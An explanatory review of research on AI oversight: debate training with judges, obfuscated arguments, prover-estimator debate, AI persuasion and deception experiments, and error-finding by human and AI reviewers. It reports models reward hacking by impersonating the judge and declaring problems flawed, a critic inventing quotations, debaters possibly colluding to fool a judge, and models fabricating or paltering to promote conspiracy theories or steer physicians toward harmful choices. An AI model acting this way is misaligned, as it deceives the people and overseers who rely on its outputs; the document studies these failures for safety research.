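In the basic version, a single model, called Alice, wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was correct. Accuracy rose and then fell, while the reward kept rising. Alice learned to write in an authoritative tone, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments that impersonated the judge. Such comments appeared in about 90% of solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. During training, the judge's explanations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

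Learning to convince the judge also carried over to new problems more easily than learning to do mathematics. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge may make the same mistakes on every question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If this holds more widely, a model could learn to exploit a judge from a fairly small number of questions and then exploit it on any question.

Two simpler remedies did worse than the basic version. Showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one led to faster reward hacking. When Alice had to write in short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, even though that format should have made the solutions easier to check.

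Adding an opponent worked better. This second player, Bob, critiqued Alice's solution before the judge decided. The same model played both roles and trained on both. The judge voted eight times on each solution. Alice's reward was the share of votes for the solution and Bob's was the share against, so if six votes favoured the solution, Alice got 0.75 and Bob got 0.25.

To see whether the judge remained reliable, Kenton and colleagues tracked its Matthews correlation coefficient:

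(correct solutions accepted × wrong solutions rejected − false acceptances × false alarms) ÷ √(all accepted × all rejected × all correct × all wrong)

The coefficient is 1 if every verdict is right and 0 if the verdicts have no relation to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct. If the judge accepts 63 of those and 6 of the wrong ones, the coefficient is 0.69. If it later accepts 69 of the correct solutions and 27 of the wrong ones, it is still right 72% of the time, but the coefficient falls to 0.20 because the judge now accepts almost every solution, right or wrong. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling coefficient as the sign of reward hacking.

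Without Bob, the coefficient fell steadily. With Bob, it stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The critic therefore recovered

(74.7 − 72.6) ÷ (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45%

of the gap. This is a gain of only about two percentage points, from four training runs with a critic and three without. It matters more that accuracy did not collapse. A developer who doesn't know the true answers can't see when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training at the right moment.

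Bob did not have to be fair for this to work. Suppose that critiques in the earlier calculation lower the approval of persuasive errors from 95% to 50% and of correct answers from 80% to 60%. The judge now rejects more correct answers, but it still approves them more often than persuasive errors, so training favours them. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They keep only Alice's first solution after training and discard everything Bob wrote.

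One set of instructions required Bob to confirm correct solutions, but training rewarded Bob only when Alice lost, and late in training Bob rarely conceded. Bob learned to point out steps that Alice had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of problems. The method can train a model to make fewer persuasive errors, but it doesn't produce a critic that reviewers can rely on.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

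In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew steadily longer. The judge was biased towards long texts, so Bob won almost every debate and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Once Bob wins regardless of the solution, Alice's reward no longer depends on being right. Kenton and colleagues set a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the reward for longer critiques. Accuracy did not collapse at any of the three limits, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and sometimes dominated.

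The limit has a drawback, because a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain. ChatGPT's failed proof of Problem 5 in First Proof might be an example, since the critic would have to explain both what the cited result covers and why the exceptions matter. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players. The remedy for one player's judge hacking worked only after they had found a way to stop the other player's.

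Wells and colleagues (2026) also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge, but had less success. The solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge became less reliable. Kenton and colleagues point out that Wells's team used easier problems, most of which the model could solve and grade before training. They think Wells's team restricted how much the model could reason so that it would still have something to learn.

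The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a solver can improve even while a dishonest critic makes the judge reject many correct solutions, as long as correct solutions still win more often than wrong ones. Those rejections may be acceptable to a developer who wants a better solver, but they are a serious problem for a reviewer who has to decide whether a particular solution is correct.

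Reward hacking came faster when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before it answered and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. Bob also began to invent quotations from Alice's solutions, and the judge often believed them. Letting Alice reply brought accuracy almost back to the level the stronger judge had reached without a reply. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, a reply had brought no improvement, because Bob's critique alone was enough to keep that judge reliable.

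These experiments used mathematics problems with definite answers, and a judge and players from the same family of models. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive arguments to be harder to resist on subjective questions, where the judge has no calculation to check. Brown-Cohen and Kenton add that debate works only if both sides try to win. Two models that were already untrustworthy could instead cooperate to fool the judge.

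### Flaws that nobody can find

A critic can help only by finding an error in the argument. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which this was often impossible. People debated physics problems in front of human judges, and the dishonest side could build a long argument in which neither side knew which step was false. The honest side knew the conclusion was wrong but couldn't show where the argument failed. Barnes and Christiano call such arguments "obfuscated arguments".

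People can sometimes know that an error exists without being able to find it. Bob didn't have this problem in the debate about how many primes there are below 1,000. He could count the primes in each half of the range and so always knew which of Alice's figures to challenge.

The number 8,051 is 83 × 97. Fermat's little theorem implies that if 8,051 were prime, dividing 2 to the power of 8,050 by 8,051 would leave a remainder of 1. The actual remainder is 2,274, which proves that 8,051 is not prime without revealing either factor. Computers can quickly run a more reliable test of this kind on numbers with hundreds of digits, but nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors of such numbers. Much of modern encryption depends on that difference.

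Suppose a number with 617 digits is the product of two huge primes, and Alice says it is prime. She splits the numbers from 2 up to its square root into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false, but he would have to find the factor to know which one.

Bob has to challenge a range, so he picks one at random. Alice divides it into ten smaller ranges and makes the same claim about each, and they repeat this until they reach a single number, which is almost certainly not a factor. The judge does the division, finds that Alice is right about that number, and declares her the winner.

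Bob could offer his own argument, with a proof that the test is reliable. But Alice can reply that his proof must contain a mistake, though she can't tell where. The judge then has two long arguments, and Alice and Bob each say that the other's contains an error they can't find.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would work for long. Bob could explain that finding factors is extremely hard, so his failure to find one means little, while a mistake in a short proof should be easy to find. In the physics debates, however, they found no way for the honest side to explain to a judge how dishonest arguments differed from honest ones.

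The dishonest side also doesn't need to know where the flaw is. In a general recipe described by Barnes and Christiano, the debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and supports their answer, then repeat the process many times. If the answer is wrong, some of the claims will probably be false too, but the debater doesn't need to know which. A sincere person looking for reasons to believe something could easily do much the same by accident.

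Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one step in a 200-step argument is false, a reviewer who checks ten steps has a 5% chance of finding it. Rejecting every long argument wouldn't work either, because honest ones can be just as long. Barnes and Christiano reached around 30 claims before they had laid out half of one honest answer to a physics problem. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about an individual claim. Barnes and Christiano consider that unreasonable to expect.

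They conclude that debate can establish a conclusion only when the argument for it is short enough to check or robust enough to survive a few mistakes, and that many important decisions have no such argument. An expert may have justified confidence from long experience but be unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson can verify. Earlier mathematical results about debate avoided this problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the false step.

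### Estimating where the flaw might be

One reply is to stop requiring Bob to find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the two sides different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then chooses one whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one that a human judge can check directly.

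At that point, Alice's reward is

s × (t − p)

where p is Bob's probability, t is 1 if the judge finds the claim true and 0 if it is false, and s is +1 if Alice said that Bob's probability was too low and −1 if she said it was too high. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Consider the ten ranges again, and suppose for simplicity that the judge could check one of them directly. Bob knows that exactly one contains a factor, so he gives each claim of "no factor here" a 90% chance of being true. Suppose Alice picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten she gains 0.1, and once she loses 0.9, so on average she gets

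0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If she says that 90% is too high, she also averages zero. She could do better only if she knew where the factor is, and neither she nor Bob knows. Hiding the flaw from both sides used to win her the debate, but it no longer helps her.

Bob can say that each of the ten claims is 90% likely and that one of them is certainly false, so his probabilities can be consistent with his view that the large number is not prime. Consistency matters because Alice also earns rewards before the last round. If Bob's probabilities for the smaller claims imply a different probability for the larger claim than he gave earlier, Alice earns a reward by saying in which direction he was wrong. Bob therefore can't dismiss a sound argument as a whole and then accept all of its parts.

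The main theorem compares what honest and dishonest provers can earn. Let d be the number of rounds and ρ a measure of how fragile Alice's argument is. If the theorem's assumptions hold, an honest Alice can expect at least

1 ÷ ρ^(d+1)

on nearly every question, whatever Bob does. For any strategy Alice might use, there is also a Bob who holds her average reward to at most

(share of questions Alice answers correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1) + η

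where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by computing more. An Alice who is right on 60% of questions can therefore earn only slightly more than 60% of what an honest Alice is guaranteed. If training finds the strategies that earn the most, it will favour true answers. Bob needs more computing power than Alice, but not the enormous amount it would take to find every hidden flaw, provided that Alice breaks each claim into only a few parts.

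The guarantee for honest provers requires that Alice can answer every smaller claim in her argument correctly and that the argument is stable. An argument is stable if, when each smaller claim has probability at most ε of being wrong, the larger claim changes with probability at most ρ × ε.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with the claim that most studies of a drug found it effective. If two-thirds of the studies found it effective, a quarter of those would have to be seriously flawed to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. If a claim depends on all ten of its parts being true, ρ is 10, and the procedure does little better than checking parts at random. Most mathematical proofs are fragile in this way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in Lean and use the estimator only for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

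If Alice is right but has only a fragile argument, Bob can defeat her by giving slightly low probabilities to many of its parts, which produces a false alarm. The limit on what a dishonest Alice can earn does not depend on stability, so fragile arguments don't give her a way to win. A false alarm is probably the safer kind of error, but it means that Alice cannot establish some true conclusions even when she and Bob both know they are true.

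Stability is also difficult to define correctly. A 2025 preprint defined it in a way that made the proof of the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined the project found the error, and the July 2026 version contains their corrected definition.

The theorem also assumes that the human judge is right about the claims at the end of each debate. If people systematically misjudge those claims, Alice can still learn to exploit their mistakes, so prover-estimator debate does not solve the problem of training for approval. The theorem's guarantee concerns average rewards over many debates, which is useful for training a model, but a reviewer can't use it to check whether the verdict in one debate is correct.

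It is also unclear whether training would produce a good estimator. The proof shows that one exists by describing how to construct it, but this requires the true answers to all the smaller claims, so nobody can do it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator on reading-comprehension questions, using models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear improvement, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The larger models did not learn reliably either.

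Guan and Hou think the main problem is that the incentives in the theory don't translate into something the training algorithm can learn, though they say this does not refute the theory. The models also did poorly on much more basic parts of the task. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50%. Guan and Hou did not test arguments with hidden flaws, so their experiment provides little evidence on whether a more capable estimator could resist obfuscation.

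## Whether true conclusions persuade better than false ones

All four views depend on how much more persuasive true conclusions are than false ones. Training on a judge's approval goes wrong only if the judge approves some false answers more often than true ones. Debate works only if judges side more often with whoever is right. A reviewer who never learns the correct answers can judge a source's track record only by how convincing its past answers seemed, which is useless if errors seem just as convincing. The less a reader can tell from the prose whether a conclusion is true, the stronger the case for ignoring the prose and running a test.

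Everyday arguments can't show how much being true helps a conclusion persuade, because people who argue for true claims often know more and care more about accuracy. Researchers therefore randomly assign persuaders to argue for the right or wrong answer, so that the only systematic difference between the arguments is which answer they support.

### A quiz with paid persuaders

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a ten-question quiz of trivia, illusions and forecasts, with two possible answers to each question. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers. Some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and others with a person who earned money for persuading them. The researchers told the persuader which answer to argue for on each question, and about half the time it was the wrong one.

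Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 89% of the time when that answer was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. With human persuaders, the figures were 85% and 35%. These gaps overstate how much more persuasive true conclusions are, because many quiz takers would have chosen the right answer without any persuasion.

Suppose 70% of quiz takers would have answered correctly without any persuasion. A persuader who said nothing would then appear to succeed 70% of the time when assigned the right answer and 30% of the time when assigned a wrong one. Compared with that baseline, Claude gained about 19 points when it argued for the truth and 16 when it argued for a falsehood, a small difference. But only 30% of quiz takers would have answered wrongly, and Claude won over about 62% of them, compared with 22% of those who would have answered correctly. So the same data can show almost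 no truth advantage or a large one, depending on whether one counts everybody or only those who would not already have chosen the answer Claude argued for.

The second way of counting partly measures what people knew beforehand. So does the advantage for true conclusions that Jones and colleagues found. It appeared only among people who were already very confident, and only when the adviser gave reasons.

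Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders by about 3 percentage points when arguing for right answers and 10 when arguing for wrong ones, so being right added fewer points to Claude's persuasiveness than to theirs. That may only be because 85% for right answers left little room for improvement.

### People who start out undecided

Another way to deal with prior knowledge is to pick claims that people are unsure about. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about and to rate their belief in it from 0 to 100. An AI system then argued a randomly chosen side, for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. Most people started near the middle of the scale, so their belief could move about as far up as down.

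The first experiment used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, the second used its standard form, and the third instructed it to use only accurate arguments. The fourth used newer models with their normal safeguards but allowed them to invent evidence. An AI system with web access checked each model's claims.

| Model | Change in belief when it argued against the theory | Change when it argued for the theory | False claims when arguing for it |
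|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o was about as persuasive when arguing for false conclusions as for true ones, unless it was told to be accurate. In the first experiment, the upper end of the confidence interval for the average advantage of true conclusions was only about one point on the 100-point scale. The newer models changed people's beliefs more, and whether true or false conclusions persuaded better varied by model.

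In the first experiment, true conclusions produced large shifts in belief more often than false ones did, a difference the averages don't show. Belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory, but in only 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The AI persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, and persuaded a smaller number to largely abandon one. If a reviewer accepts a conclusion only when nearly certain of it, the large shifts matter more than the average.

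People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The share who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after arguments against it. That share rose by about 9 points after arguments for the theory from either Claude or Grok, though neither increase was quite statistically significant. Reviewers might therefore answer more cautiously if asked whether they would put their name to a conclusion than if asked whether they believe it, though nobody in the experiment actually posted anything.

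This design has its own weakness, which is that the false conclusion was nearly always that there was a conspiracy. Costello and colleagues classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true. A story about a secret plot may be more interesting than a denial, whether or not it is true. In the first experiment, participants said that the AI arguing for the theory gave them more new information, and they rated its arguments as stronger, although ratings pooled across all four experiments slightly favoured the AI arguing against. The results therefore show that falsehoods of this kind can persuade about as well as the truth, but they leave open whether the truth has an advantage when two rival explanations are equally interesting.

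### What a persuader gains by inventing facts

Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and made no significant difference to its success in arguing against them. Part of the drop came from the model failing to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it should have. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory as it brought in accurate information, and belief fell by 14 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it was still 64% as persuasive as the standard version.

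A much larger study suggests the opposite about whether inventing claims helps persuade people. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models try to change the opinions of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. They rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations, using an AI system whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The study can show whether more persuasive models make more accurate claims, but not whether true conclusions persuade better than false ones, because most political opinions are neither true nor false.

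AI models mostly made less accurate claims when they were more persuasive. The strongest predictor of persuasion was the number of checkable claims in a conversation, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But as models made more claims, a larger share of them was false. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, and the accurate share fell from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, a conversation contained about seven false claims, compared with about one in an average conversation.

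| Comparison | Change in persuasion | Change in share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 points |
| Open models optimised to persuade, using a reward model | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Model told to fabricate instead of only to use information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

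The last two rows suggest that inaccuracy is a by-product of persuasion, not its cause. Models trained on examples became more accurate and were no less persuasive. When a model was instructed to fabricate, its accuracy fell but it did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, false claims persuaded no better than true ones once Hackenburg and colleagues controlled for the total number of claims. However, the fabrication test was weak because the instruction raised the share of false claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

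Hackenburg's result is consistent with the conspiracy experiments if the advantage of inventing facts depends on how much true evidence each side has. Both sides of an argument about taxes or immigration can find plenty of real facts, so a persuader gains little by making them up. Few real facts support the claim that the government sprays chemicals from aeroplanes to control people, so a persuader who has to be accurate soon runs out of them. If this is right, a rule against making up facts protects reviewers best when the true evidence strongly favours one side. It would protect them much less in a scientific dispute where respectable data support a false hypothesis.

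An AI can raise belief in a conspiracy theory even when its claims are mostly accurate. In the first two experiments by Costello and colleagues, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief in the theory by about 11 points. The AI did this by paltering, which means choosing suggestive facts, leaving out context and placing true statements together to imply something false. A reviewer who checked every claim could find almost nothing wrong and still accept a false conclusion. To catch the error, the reviewer has to find out what was left out, which is a good reason to hear from someone arguing the other side.

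### Arguments on the page

Reviewers often have to judge a written argument without being able to question its author. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested short written explanations with 589 participants. Each participant rated 20 statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI system then told them, sometimes wrongly, whether each statement was true, and they could revise their rating. Some participants got only the verdict, and others also got an explanation written by GPT-3, which is very weak by today's standards.

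A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Deceptive explanations also moved ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones.

This looks like a negative truth advantage, but Danry and colleagues had not planned the comparison, and they measured how far ratings moved in either direction. If participants already leaned towards the right answer, an honest explanation could move them only a little further, while a deceptive one could move them most of the way across the scale. The finding that explanations make a wrong verdict more persuasive is more secure, because the comparison group got the same wrong verdicts without explanations.

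Deceptive explanations were less persuasive when they were logically invalid, meaning that their statements wouldn't support the verdict even if they were all true. An invented example is "The city banned the pesticide because it harms bees", which gives a reason to want a ban but no evidence that there was one. So people respond to the quality of an argument and not only to its tone. This gives true conclusions some advantage, because any argument for a false conclusion must have either invalid logic or a false premise. But a reader who doesn't know the subject can't detect a false premise from the logic alone. Scores on a test of people's ability to resist their first, intuitive answer did not predict who would resist the deceptive explanations.

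*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in the Journal of Medical Internet Research in which 20 doctors in emergency medicine and trauma surgery, from four German hospitals, each read four abstracts written by GPT-5. Half of the abstracts made accurate claims, and the other half made false claims with a plausible explanation. The doctors said they would act on 31 of the 40 accurate abstracts and 23 of the 40 false ones.

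The doctors said they would act on accurate abstracts 78% of the time and on false ones 58% of the time, a likelihood ratio of 1.35. If half of all such abstracts are accurate, learning that a doctor would act on one raises the chance that it is accurate only from 50% to 57%. Yesil overstates the similarity slightly in writing that the doctors fell for false abstracts almost as often as they accepted true ones. However, the study had so few doctors that the ratio's confidence interval runs from 0.98 to 1.85, so they may have been no more likely to act on accurate abstracts than on false ones. They gave both kinds nearly the same scores for structure and grammar. They scored the accurate ones slightly higher for accuracy, but that difference could easily be chance. The survey asked only what the doctors would do, and a doctor with a real patient might well read beyond the abstract.

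Conversation is generally more persuasive than static text. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% more persuasive than 200-word messages by the same model for GPT-4o, and 52% more for GPT-4.5. At least a third of the effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained a month later. Format can therefore explain why some experiments find larger shifts than others. It doesn't explain why only some find that true conclusions persuade better than false ones, because liars and honest advisers have the same chance to answer objections in a conversation.

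### When someone tells the model to mislead

Most of these experiments involve deliberate deception, because the researchers told the model what to argue. They show what someone could achieve by misusing a model, but not how often models mislead people unprompted.

The starkest results come from specialists working in their own field. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 225 physicians worked through anonymised cases from neurocritical care, the treatment of life-threatening conditions of the brain and nervous system. Each physician used the same model under two conditions, without knowing it. The model steered them towards correct options in one condition and harmful options in the other. Other experts had agreed in advance which options were correct and which were harmful.

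| | Helpful model | Hostile model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 | 190 |

Clinical experience did not clearly protect physicians from the hostile model. Of the 190 physicians who made a harmful decision with it, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering or manipulation. Physicians made the decision the model promoted more often when it was helpful (83%) than when it was hostile (49%), but, as with the quiz, some of that difference must come from decisions they would have got right alone. The size of that share is unknown because no group worked unaided.

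Training in using AI doesn't reliably prevent such mistakes either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult GPT-4o. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The researchers planted serious errors in GPT-4o's suggestions for some of the physicians, and those physicians scored significantly lower than the others. Because the trial included no physicians without the training, it doesn't show whether they would have done worse without it.

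Someone who wants to mislead people also needs a model that will cooperate. Standard GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories in 97% of the conversations in which Costello and colleagues asked it to, as often as the version without safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 also did so in 97%, Grok 4 in 94%, Gemini 3 Pro in 88% and GPT-5.2 in only 21%. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people GPT-5.2 was supposed to convince. Developers can therefore give true conclusions an advantage that readers' own judgement doesn't. But one model's refusal does little to stop someone who can switch to another.

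### What helps readers

In the conspiracy experiments, people who had heard the AI argue for their theory learned afterwards that it had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. One participant's confidence that the government uses aeroplane trails to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation with GPT-4o, then fell to 10% after the correction. In the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by an average of 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Conditions were nearly ideal, since the correction was immediate, addressed the specific claims each person had heard and came with an admission of deception.

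Readers can also form their own view before they look at the AI's. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it first. Changing the order takes almost no effort, but it helps only reviewers who know enough to form a view.

For everyone else, one proposal is to teach the signs of manipulation. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) analysed 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers had examined, and sorted the claims' persuasion strategies into 13 groups, such as appeals to fear and to authority. They turned the results into a briefing on how common the strategies are and which tend to occur together. The full version also includes a reminder that a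 persuasive technique doesn't prove a claim false.

In a trial with 749 American adults, each participant read one of several briefings or none, then rated the believability of 7 true claims and 13 AI-generated false claims from 1 to 7. The measure of success was the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false claims. The full briefing widened this gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing, which was not statistically significant. It widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.80) for claims about topics that people called unfamiliar, and by 0.04 points for claims about familiar ones.

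Belief in true claims averaged about 5.1 out of 7 whatever people had read. This matters because a briefing that simply made people more suspicious would lead them to reject more true claims as well as more false ones. But the benefit for unfamiliar claims is uncertain. People reported their familiarity after the briefing, which might have affected their answers, and 15% of those given a strategy briefing dropped out, compared with 8% of the others. Few participants seem to have used what they learned, since after a briefing people named one of the strategies in only 4.1% of their explanations for ratings of false claims, compared with 1.3% without a briefing.

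Guo and colleagues also tested the briefings on language models that played the part of American adults, and the effects were much larger. With GPT-4o-mini, the full briefing widened the gap by 1.29 points, more than five times as much as with people. These results are evidence about AI reviewers and predict human responses poorly, but they show why the briefing should include the reminder. When Gemini 2.5 Flash was told about the strategies without the reminder, it became more suspicious of true claims but not of false ones, and its gap halved from 0.88 to 0.44. With the reminder, the gap grew to 1.96.

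Guo and colleagues also let a model use the same knowledge to write false claims, again testing them only on simulated readers. The claims' believability rose slightly, from 2.68 to 2.94 out of 7, but briefing the simulated readers lowered it by more than that increase. Nobody has shown that briefing would help human readers as much.

The playbook is also limited because it came from viral falsehoods, where fear, conspiracy and group loyalty are common. A flawed proof or a fabricated medical abstract usually contains none of them. Looking up a claim is likely to help a reviewer of expert work more than looking for rhetoric, but several of these experiments deliberately prevented participants from looking anything up. The quiz researchers excluded anyone who used a search engine or an AI tool, and Jones and colleagues told participants not to consult outside sources. Such rules are necessary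 to measure the effect of an argument alone, but people who can check a claim may do considerably better than these results suggest, as long as the person trying to persuade them hasn't planted the evidence they find.

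## How many errors reviewers find

Professional reviewers have the whole document and more time than participants in most persuasion experiments, but they also miss errors. In ordinary peer review, nobody can count the missed errors because nobody knows how many the paper contained.

Researchers get round this by planting errors in a published paper, sending it to reviewers who don't know where the errors are, and counting how many the reviewers report. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) gives typical examples. One changes a "2.25×" speed-up to "2.5×" in the abstract but not in the results. Another changes a statement that the authors trained and tested a model on separate data to say that they used the same data for both.

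Planting errors in papers lets researchers compare reviewers on the same known flaws. It is much less useful for measuring false alarms, because published papers have flaws of their own, and a complaint about something nobody planted may well be correct. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones, and nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers.

### What human reviewers miss

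*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. In it, 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal, received three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third.

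Reviewers noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments, more often than any other error. This flaw could invalidate a trial's main result. If healthier patients tend to get the new drug, for example, the drug will look better than it is. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed the flaw, compared with less than 40% of those who did not reject it.

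Training helped reviewers very little. Schroter and colleagues randomly assigned reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-taught course or no training, and those who took a course found only slightly more errors. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 reviewers and found that training did not improve their reports, although the confidence interval was fairly wide. A short course may not be enough to improve someone's reviewing.

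Suppose a reviewer who finds an average of three out of nine errors has a one-in-three chance of noticing each error, independently of the others. This reviewer has a 97% chance of noticing at least one of the nine, and one serious error is often enough to send a paper back. But a persuasive but false conclusion may depend on a single false step, as in ChatGPT's failed proof of Problem 5, and this reviewer would miss that step two times out of three. At least one of three such reviewers would find it 70% of the time, but only if they missed errors independently of one another.

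Naturally occurring flaws don't seem to be easier to spot. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which peer reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials.

### What AI reviewers miss

Liu and Shah (2023) gave GPT-4 thirteen short computer science papers with one planted error each, and it found seven of the errors. Errors in full-length papers were harder to find. For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues produced 713 altered papers by having AI models insert errors that invalidated a key claim in papers from a leading machine learning conference. The best of five models, GPT-5, included the faulty passage among its ten best guesses 39.1% of the time and among its three best guesses 19.2% of the time.

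Three benchmarks have higher scores. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, from econometrics to genomics. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers on astrophysics and machine learning, and tested twelve systems, including their own, SKEPTHICAL.

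| Benchmark | Best system | Errors it caught | Errors caught by at least one system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, eight fields | OpenAIReview, running GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 83.3% (six models) |
| Litvak, psychology | GPT-5.5 | 71% | 93% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, astrophysics | SKEPTHICAL | 70.6% | – |
| Zubeldia and colleagues, machine learning | GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | – |

The models have improved, but the tests also differ. FLAWS allowed ten guesses per paper, while GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 each. Its 71 catches were about one comment in seven. Litvak did not assess the other comments, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

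AI reviewers can find many more errors when given detailed instructions. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the same models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of checks to perform. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 12% of the astrophysics errors with the short request and 37% with the long instructions. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, went from 29% to 61%. It had the same tools both times, but with the short request it just read the paper and replied. With the long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts to check the numbers and equations.

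This may explain why AI systems do so badly when asked for an ordinary review. *ProReviewer* (2026) reports a test on 115 papers, each with one planted logical error. The best system mentioned the error in 27% of its reviews. Sometimes the system had recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the review.

AI reviewers are weakest at noticing what is missing. Every system missed the same seven of Litvak's 100 errors, and all seven were deletions. In one paper, Litvak removed the details of the authors' advance plan and their statement that they had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing details, but none of the systems did. Litvak did not check all 100 errors by hand, so some may have been faulty, but a few faulty ones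 would not change the overall pattern.

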